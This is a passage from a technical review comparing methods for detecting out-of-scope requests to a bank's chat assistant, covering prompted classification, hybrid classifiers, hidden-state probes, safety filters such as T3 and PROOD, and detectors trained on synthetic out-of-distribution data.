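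With the option added, the models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists of random choices. For lists of close distractors, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on one dataset and only 7% to 37% on another. The difference between random choices and close distractors resembles the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD text. In a test of this option in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered only 3.2% of questions correctly and usually picked a well-known name instead.

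How the prompt introduces the option also matters. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice maths questions and let the models write "ABSTAIN". All their prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers. One gave no further instruction about when to abstain, one told the model to abstain when uncertain, and one told it to abstain when no listed option was valid. The table shows how often models still picked an option on questions they had consistently answered correctly before the removal.

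| Model | Penalty only | Abstain if uncertain | Abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Explicitly telling the models that the list might contain no valid answer helped all of them. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which saw only the third instruction, still picked an option 10% and 19% of the time. The study did not measure how often models abstained when the correct answer was still listed, so part of the gain could come from models abstaining more readily.

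"Abstain if uncertain" had a weak effect, so wordings such as "if unsure, answer unknown" call for caution. A chat model can be quite sure what "What is in my bank accounts?" means, but the bank wants to know whether the request is on the list. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared "none of the above" with "I don't know" as the option that tells a model to stop selecting answers. "None of the above" gave one to two percentage points more exactly correct answers in three small models.

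*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that calculated a valid answer, found that it wasn't listed, and kept recalculating to match a listed number instead of choosing the option "Something else".

### Ten methods on six datasets

The broadest comparison of prompts for near-OOD requests is by Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*. They tested GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, on Banking77, CLINC150, DSTC Finance and three in-house datasets of real requests from banking, insurance and telecoms. They treated half of each dataset's intents as ID and the rest as OOD.

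They presented every intent as a tool that the model could call, with an extra tool called "fallback" for OOD requests. Because the model had to call a tool, it couldn't answer with an invented class name. Some prompts gave only the intents' names, while others added 10 or 45 example requests per intent. They also tested each of these three versions with only the five intents most similar to the request, as measured by a separate embedding model.

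The other four methods use a small classifier built on a DistilRoBERTa sentence encoder. One is a baseline in which the classifier rejects any request when its confidence is below 0.9. In the three hybrid methods, the classifier picks the most likely intent, and GPT-4o answers yes or no to whether the request matches that intent. The "balanced" prompt is worded neutrally and includes up to 45 examples of the intent. The "OOD-focused" prompt includes a warning about subtle differences. The "contrastive" prompt adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices, labeled as out of scope.

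Each cell gives the F1 on ID requests, then the share of OOD requests detected. The table omits the 45-example versions because, with the full list, they differed from the 10-example versions by less than two points on both measures.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | DSTC Finance | In-house banking | In-house insurance | In-house telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 92.7 / 42.5 | 95.9 / 56.0 | 89.2 / 78.5 | 74.7 / 81.7 | 72.3 / 85.6 | 66.3 / 86.3 |
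| Names only | 77.2 / 66.0 | 88.5 / 82.9 | 85.7 / 92.3 | 72.9 / 84.9 | 77.7 / 80.7 | 82.6 / 81.2 |
| Names, five nearest | 77.2 / 58.9 | 83.8 / 74.5 | 87.0 / 87.8 | 74.1 / 84.1 | 81.1 / 76.1 | 84.1 / 77.8 |
| Ten examples each | 90.6 / 54.9 | 94.8 / 87.1 | 91.3 / 92.7 | 90.0 / 84.3 | 91.1 / 70.7 | 78.0 / 78.6 |
| Ten examples, five nearest | 90.5 / 58.6 | 92.2 / 91.1 | 91.9 / 94.2 | 88.4 / 85.1 | 87.0 / 82.7 | 78.7 / 85.5 |
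| Hybrid, balanced | 93.0 / 62.7 | 95.8 / 96.8 | 92.1 / 95.9 | 87.3 / 84.6 | 86.4 / 79.8 | 83.1 / 83.4 |
| Hybrid, OOD-focused | 89.7 / 84.0 | 90.5 / 99.4 | 88.4 / 98.4 | 81.4 / 94.0 | 82.3 / 85.6 | 75.6 / 93.0 |
| Hybrid, contrastive | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.5 / 96.4 | 91.9 / 94.1 | 87.7 / 89.6 | 85.7 / 90.2 | 82.3 / 88.5 |

Averaged over the six datasets, overall F1 was 87.8 for the contrastive hybrid, about 84 for GPT-4o given ten examples per intent, 77 for GPT-4o given only the intent names, and 75 for the classifier alone.

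### Names, examples and the length of the list

Adding examples to the prompt clarifies what an intent covers, and it raised ID F1 on every dataset except telecoms. But detection clearly improved only on CLINC150, and it fell by 10 or 11 points on Banking77 and the insurance data, so the model had become more likely to accept requests as well as better at classifying them. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they gave ChatGPT more examples.

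Written descriptions might define an intent's limits better than examples do. For instance, a bank's description can state that an intent covers transfers between the customer's own accounts but not payments to other people, which examples would show less directly. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* uses a Claude model to write a description of each intent from its training requests, but it doesn't compare prompts with and without the descriptions. None of these studies tests whether stating an intent's limits in a description improves detection.

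Sali and Toraman tested the effect of list length by keeping a quarter of the intents as a fixed OOD set and listing a third, two thirds or all of the others. On CLINC150, increasing the list from 37 to 112 intents lowered OOD recall from 87% to 79% with names only, from 91% to 78% with ten examples each, and from 98% to 95% with the balanced hybrid. The loss of about six points that they describe for the prompt with examples is in F1, which also depends on the number of ID requests in the test. That number grew with the list, so recall is easier to interpret here.

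When the prompt listed 112 intents with ten examples each, GPT-4o still detected 78% of OOD requests. In *Beyond the Known*, ChatGPT detected a third of them with 40 intents listed. The datasets and prompts also differ, so the model is not the only possible explanation for the gap. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a Claude model detected 85.6% of CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries.

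Shortening the list of intents to the five nearest raised OOD recall on all six datasets when the prompt included examples, but lowered it on all six when the prompt gave only names. A plausible explanation is that the shorter list leaves only names that sound relevant, and the model needs examples to rule them out.

Neither Sali and Toraman nor Grote and colleagues measured the effect of class order. The order could matter, because *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) found that models sometimes answer even simple questions, such as whether "North" belongs to the set of compass directions, differently when the members of the set are reordered.

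### One step or two

When the model classifies and rejects in one answer, it has to compare every class while also considering "none". In the hybrid, a classifier picks one intent and GPT-4o only checks whether the request matches it. However, a classifier mistake can lead to a false rejection. If the classifier labels a valid transfer request "pay a bill", GPT-4o should answer "no", and the system rejects the request. This may be why the hybrids had lower ID F1 than ten-example prompting on the in-house banking and insurance data, where the classifier had few training requests.

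Much of the hybrid's advantage may come from giving the model a short list of intents with examples, rather than from using two steps. GPT-4o, given ten examples for each of the five nearest intents, detected slightly more OOD requests in a single step than the balanced hybrid did on all three in-house datasets.

The hybrid's wording also affects the trade-off between catching OOD requests and rejecting valid ones. On Banking77, the OOD-focused prompt raised recall from 62.7% to 84.0%, but the reported F1 scores imply that it also raised the share of valid requests rejected from roughly 4.5% to 12%. If the model's judgements of fit for valid and OOD requests follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold enough to reject that many more valid requests would by itself have raised recall to about 80%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a moved threshold, as in the change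 from prompt A to prompt B. The contrastive prompt is more likely to be a real improvement, because it raised recall by 5 to 10 points on four datasets while ID F1 changed by less than one point.

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* also uses two steps, but its second step compares hidden states. With Mistral-7B, out-of-scope recall rose from 38% to 78% on a dataset of requests to a health-supplement shop, while ID accuracy fell from 86% to 74%. On the fantasy-cricket data, recall rose from 21% to 95% and ID accuracy fell from 69% to 41%. The researchers note that a different threshold would limit both the accuracy loss and the recall gain. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) saves computation by running a fine-tuned language model only when the small classifier is uncertain.

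### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning could help the model detect a subtle mismatch, but it could also produce a convincing argument for the wrong class. Grote and colleagues asked for reasoning in all their prompts, so they can't isolate its effect. In OffTopicEval, reasoning had mixed effects on refusals.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested the effect of reasoning on two related tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting hallucinations. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But at a threshold that flagged only 1% of safe texts, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

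This seems to happen because reasoning pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. In one example, the model gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Such a mistake is hard to separate from a correct detection at any threshold. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of both. Overall accuracy could hide the problem, so a bank that can tolerate few false rejections should test reasoning at its own threshold.

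### Confidence stated in words

A deployer who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to add a confidence score from 0 to 100 to its verdict. The scores would give the bank a threshold to adjust, but they are coarse. Suppose the model gives 30 of 1,000 valid requests a 95% confidence of being unsupported, and never gives any request a higher score. A threshold of 95 then rejects 3% of valid requests and any higher threshold rejects nothing, so the bank can't limit false rejections to 1% and still catch any OOD requests.

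Chegini and colleagues found this problem with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Without reasoning, at a 1% false alarm rate, token probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average and stated confidence caught 10.0%. Stated confidence caught none on five of the nine datasets, although the two scores usually ranked texts similarly. With reasoning, token probabilities caught 16.8% on average and stated confidence caught 15.5%, and stated confidence did better on three datasets.

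They also told the model to call a text unsafe only if it was at least a given percentage certain. On one dataset, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Because the false alarm rate was fixed, this gain can't come merely from flagging more texts. These results are for detecting unsafe texts, and stated confidence may behave differently on unlisted intents.

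### Does the best prompt carry over to another model?

Small wording changes matter most when the prompt leaves the task unclear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and list the labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's written answers on film-review sentences, with the standard deviation across each set of ten prompts.

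| Model and format | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 4.1% ± 3.6 | 72.7% ± 21.3 |
| Instruct, plain text | 14.2% ± 15.4 | 91.3% ± 1.3 |
| Instruct, chat template | 25.6% ± 32.8 | 92.7% ± 0.4 |

Pecher and colleagues directly compared a base model with its chat version. With clear instructions, chat training made the answers more accurate and much less sensitive to wording, and adding the template helped slightly more. The benefit depends on the task, since the chat version's accuracy on news topics still varied by 4.5 points with instructions and the template. They tested no OOD text, and a prompt could change how often the model answers "none" without changing ID accuracy.

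The same prompt change can improve OOD detection in one model and worsen it in another. On the insurance data, Sali and Toraman found that adding ten examples per intent lowered GPT-4o's OOD recall from 80% to 71%, but raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 49% to 64% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 46% to 56%. On the same data, the contrastive hybrid had the best overall F1 for GPT-4o and Llama, while the balanced hybrid had the best for Gemini.

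The hybrid made the choice of model less important. On CLINC150, the three models, in the same order, detected 81%, 55% and 56% of OOD requests with names only, and 97%, 97% and 95% with the balanced hybrid. The weaker models can evidently check one suggested intent, even when they do badly with the full list.

Kim and Jung's results also differ by model. Compared with stating only the penalty, telling the model to abstain when uncertain reduced wrong choices by 11 points in GPT-4.1-nano but increased them by 7 in GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction to abstain when no option is valid worked best in all six models they compared. A bank could therefore reasonably start with that wording and retest it on both supported and unsupported requests whenever it changes models.

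## When is a separate detector better than the chat model?

A separate detector is most useful when the bank can't read the chat model's internals but needs an adjustable threshold, or when it often changes its prompt or chat model. Asking the chat model is easier when the bank's services change often, because the bank only has to edit the list in the prompt. A hidden-state detector adds the least work per request, but the bank can use one only if it runs the chat model itself.

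### Access, cost and upkeep

| Method | Access to the chat model | Extra work per request | Adjustable threshold | After a new prompt or chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state detector | Weights | Almost none | Yes | Encode the ID examples again and reset the threshold |
| Class-name probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Yes | Reset the threshold |
| Written verdict | Text only | A longer answer or a second call | Only through stated confidence, which is coarse | Retest |
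| Separate detector, request only | None | One pass through another model | Yes | Nothing, if the scope is the same |
| Separate detector, request and reply | Text only | Start of a reply, plus encoding | Yes | Collect new replies and refit |

A hidden-state detector takes little extra compute because it reads vectors that the assistant computes anyway. But if the detector needs its own prompt, such as a task question, the service has to run the chat model twice.

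A detector that reads only the customer's words gives the same score whatever the system prompt contains, but it can give wrong results when the assistant's scope changes. If the bank starts to offer balance enquiries and updates only the system prompt, the detector will keep rejecting requests that the assistant can now handle. Updating the detector can make it less accurate on requests it already accepted, so the bank should retest supported requests after each update. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which treats new jailbreaks as OOD inputs and trains on them after deployment, adapted to new attacks in two update steps and kept an F1 of over 85% on in-distribution data.

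The best figures on speed come from safety filters. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured an average response time of 0.04 seconds for the fastest open-source filter it tested, 0.42 seconds for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.97 seconds for GPT-4o. A small classifier would therefore avoid the noticeable delay that a second call to a large model could add to every request.

A separate detector can also be a large language model. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a ready-made check, sends each message to a second language model along with the deployer's description of the business. The deployer also sets a confidence threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. The check needs no training data, but it is still prompted detection, so the bank has to retest it whenever the second model changes.

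### Measuring how typical a request is

*Trust The Typical* (2026) describes T3, a safety filter that needs no harmful examples because it flags prompts unlike a stored collection of acceptable ones. Its main version stores about 40,000 ordinary instructions and uses three small embedding models to turn each instruction into a vector.

For each embedding model, T3 compares a new prompt $y$ with $m$ stored prompts $x_i$. Let $B(x_i)$ be the ball around $x_i$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest stored prompt, and $B(y)$ the ball around $y$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. T3 computes four statistics:

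- Precision is 1 if $y$ lies inside at least one ball $B(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls $B(x_i)$ that contain $y$, divided by $km$.
- Recall is the share of stored prompts that lie inside $B(y)$.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one stored prompt lies inside $B(y)$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the stored prompts are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and $k = 1$, so the ball around each stored prompt has a radius of 1. A new prompt at 1.5 lies inside two balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. A new prompt at 5 lies inside none, so both values are 0. With three embedding models, each prompt gets twelve numbers. T3 then fits a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from acceptable prompts, and flags new prompts whose numbers are unusual.

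T3's reported false-positive rates seem to be the share of harmful prompts it misses when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, which is the usual meaning of FPR95. The paper instead describes them as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. But one test had 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, and the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones.

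The table gives results for the support-vector version. PolyGuard is a classifier trained on harmful examples.

| Harmful text | T3: AUROC | T3: FPR95 | PolyGuard: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 54.5% |
| Human-resources policy violations | 0.998 | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts against safe but sensitive ones | 0.934 | 25.2% | 53.2% |
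| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusals | 0.580 | 87.6% | 87.1% |

T3 did better than PolyGuard on most of these tests, but not better than every alternative. On Civil Comments, Google's Perspective API had an FPR95 of 14.1%.

The high scores may also partly reflect differences in the kind of text, because in most tests the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones came from another source, such as Twitter. A detector could separate these without recognising harm, and might flag harmless tweets too. T3 did worse on HarmBench and XSTest, where the harmful text looks more like an ordinary request. As usual, near-OOD text was harder to detect than far-OOD text. No method did much better than chance when the researchers used preferred assistant replies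 as ID and rejected ones as OOD, with some pairs differing by only a word. Nearly all methods did extremely well with maths problems as ID and cooking or philosophy as OOD.

Recall and coverage also depend on which other new prompts T3 processes at the same time, which is a further problem for the bank. In the example, if the nearest other new prompt is at 5.5, the ball around the prompt at 5 contains no stored prompts and its recall is 0. If the nearest is at 1.5, the ball includes the stored prompt at 2, and recall is 1/3. In general, the ball around a lone OOD request extends until it includes $k$ ordinary requests. It will then include roughly as many stored prompts as the ball around a supported request, so recall and coverage will look normal.

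The benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts, which can be neighbours of each other. A bank with a few varied OOD requests would have to rely more on precision and density, which don't depend on the other new prompts. With only those two statistics, T3's FPR95 was 21% to 35% on four tests, compared with at most 1.6% with all four.

Changing the chat model wouldn't affect T3, but changing the embedding model could. With a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters, T3's FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2% to 41%.

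T3 is fast enough for routine use. On one Nvidia H200 processor, it took 60 to 156 milliseconds to check batches of 8 to 64 replies. Llama Guard, a language model trained as a safety filter, took 677 milliseconds for a batch of eight. The paper suggests using T3 to screen out clear outliers and a reasoning model for cases near the boundary. Sali and Toraman also combine methods, pairing a small classifier with GPT-4o, and Feng and colleagues added distance scores to a guard model in the MOOD benchmark.

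### Scoring the request together with the reply

A request can be ambiguous when it is a detector's only input. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which could be about violence or about a child process in an operating system. The chat model's reply may show which meaning the model inferred.

The deployer first names a kind of OOD request, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 then writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't. Each prompt contains a random word from a list of 1,000 common words to add variety. The target chat model answers all 400. An encoder turns each prompt into a vector $P$ and each reply into a vector $R$, and PROOD joins them into one vector $z$.

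PROOD then fits one Gaussian distribution, $p_+$, to the pairs that match the label and another, $p_-$, to those that don't. A new pair's score is

$$\Lambda(z) = \log \frac{p_+(z)}{p_-(z)},$$

so a high score means that the pair looks OOD. If $P$ and $R$ each have $d$ coordinates, a full covariance matrix has about $2d^2$ separate entries, far too many to estimate from 200 examples. Tint keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of $P$ and $R$, which leaves $3d$ numbers. The restriction is essential, because the version with a full matrix had an F1 of 0 on all three benchmarks.

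The service can check a request before it finishes the reply. PROOD updates the score after each token and stops when the probability of the OOD label passes 0.99 or falls below 0.01. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it accepts the request.

The benchmarks cover requests that need unavailable tools or live data (TrustLLM), toxic requests mixed with harmless ones that sound toxic (OR-Bench), and harmful instructions (AdvBench). The table gives F1 scores. COOD is an earlier detector that Tint adapted to score the prompt alone.

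| Method | TrustLLM | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| COOD, prompt only | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| COOD's scoring rule, apparently on prompt and reply | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

Tint doesn't test PROOD without the reply, so comparing the two COOD rows gives the best estimate of what the reply adds. If the rows differ only in whether the reply is included, it adds about two points of F1 on the first two benchmarks and five on AdvBench, where Tint describes the prompts as disguised with junk text.

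Some of the other baseline figures can't be right. On AdvBench, COOD has a reported AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR95 of 7.8%. A detector with that FPR95 accepts 95% of ID inputs and rejects 92.2% of OOD inputs at the same threshold. It therefore ranks at least 0.95 × 0.922 ≈ 87.6% of ID-OOD pairs correctly, which means its AUROC must be at least 0.876. These errors make the size of PROOD's advantage uncertain.

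In the bank example, the reply helps detection only if the assistant responds differently to unsupported requests. "I can't see your accounts" would be a useful clue. But if the assistant mistakes the balance enquiry for a transfer and replies "How much would you like to send?", the reply looks like one to a supported request. PROOD may therefore do worst on the near-OOD requests that the chat model gets wrong.

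### Training on OOD examples from a language model

A deployer who can describe likely OOD requests can have a language model write examples of them. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B Instruct in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. For near-OOD text, the prompt included ID examples as a guide. For far-OOD text, the model first wrote a few seed examples and then used them to produce more. The researchers removed poor and repetitive examples, then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to sort text into two ID classes and a third class for everything OOD.

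The ID data were Civil Comments, which the model classified as toxic or not, and BeaverTails conversations, which it classified as unethical or safe. The table gives FPR95 for eight pairs of ID and OOD data. The first results column shows the best result from four standard scores (MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE) for each pair, and the last shows the results of a detector trained on real OOD text.

| ID data | OOD data | Best standard score | Synthetic OOD | Real OOD |
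|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Film-review sentences | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, machine-written hate speech | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
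| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

A ninth pair used chat and reasoning data with a reward model. Synthetic examples worked perfectly on maths and programming problems, but the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD text in the last two rows. Real examples helped considerably in those rows, so a bank that has collected some unsupported requests should use them.

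The comparison with the standard scores favours the detector trained on synthetic examples, because those examples imitated the kind of text in the test, while the standard detectors had only ID data. Training on varied examples can help with kinds of text that the deployer didn't anticipate. A detector trained on synthetic hate speech and maths problems also had an FPR95 of 0 on programming problems. But programming problems are very unlike online comments, so this result is only weak evidence that such training would help with unlisted banking requests.

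Abbas and colleagues also left the ID classifier unchanged and trained a second model only to detect OOD text. With film-review sentences as OOD, this lowered FPR95 from 10.2% to 8.1% and kept ID accuracy at 92.0%, compared with 90.0% for the three-class model. A separate detector can therefore work as well as a combined one without affecting classification. The generator doesn't have to be large, since examples from Llama 3 8B gave an FPR95 of 13.6% on the same test.

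*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) applies the idea to off-topic prompts. It warns that synthetic data may not match real use, especially across several languages or where context matters, and that "off topic" is hard to define when a system prompt is very open-ended. The bank has an easier task because it can list related services it doesn't offer, such as balance enquiries and loan applications, and ask for many versions of each. Chow and Lam's results on synthetic intents suggest this can work.

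### Keeping a small model to one domain

In the "Scoping LLMs" project, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues compared asking a model to detect OOD questions with detecting them from its hidden states. They tried to restrict two small Llama 3.2 models to the science and technology questions in MMLU, treating all other subjects as OOD. They tested fine-tuning, a prompt telling the model to reject other subjects, the model as its own classifier, and a probe (a logistic regression on the hidden states). For the classifiers, a rejected question counted as a wrong answer, so a good method keeps accuracy high on science and technology and lowers it to zero on other subjects.

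| Method | 3B: science | 3B: humanities | 1B: science | 1B: humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 50.7% | 67.0% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 37.0% | 45.1% |
| Rejection prompt | 47.6% | 51.5% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| Model as its own classifier | 48.6% | 54.5% | 27.0% | 36.1% |
| Probe | 43.5% | 0.6% | 20.1% | 0.7% |

Only the probe restricted the models to science questions. With it, the 3B model lost about one in seven of its correct answers on science questions and the 1B model lost nearly half, although Delcourt and colleagues describe the effect on these questions as minimal. A less strict threshold might have preserved more correct answers.

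The project's numbers are also noisy. Using the 3B model as its own classifier appeared to raise its accuracy on social sciences from 59% to 65%, but a filter that only turns answers into rejections can't raise accuracy unless the questions or the answering procedure also change. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, although the probe's effect on humanities is far too large to be noise.

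The experiment covers two small models and one benchmark, and the other subjects are mostly far-OOD. It doesn't include a separate detector. Larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed rejection prompts much better in OffTopicEval, so the weak prompting results may not apply to them.

### Does the detector need to know what the chat model can handle?

One objection to a separate detector is that it has no information about the chat model's abilities. It might reject an unusually worded transfer request that the model would handle well, or accept one in a language that the model handles badly. A detector that uses the model's hidden states or probabilities could detect at least some of the requests that the model handles badly.

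The deployer decides what counts as OOD, regardless of what the chat model can answer. Delcourt and colleagues compare this with computer security, where a system blocks access by default and allows only what a user needs. They argue that an organisation's purpose should set the limits of its AI service. OpenAI's check follows the same principle, since the deployer writes the description of the business and its acceptable topics.

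This answers the objection for requests outside the bank's services, but not for supported requests that the model gets wrong. Those require a measure of uncertainty about the answer, which a separate OOD detector can't replace.

A deployer can, however, define the scope to exclude inputs the model is known to handle badly. Abbas and colleagues did this with a reward model that picked the better answer 98% of the time on chat but only 58% of the time on reasoning. They treated chat as ID and reasoning as OOD, and trained a small classifier on the reward model's last-token representation to tell them apart. The classifier was 94.8% accurate with synthetic OOD examples and 95.2% accurate with real ones. The bank could test its assistant on each service and send requests for the services it handles worst to a person. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the chat model, even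 if the detector read only the customer's words.
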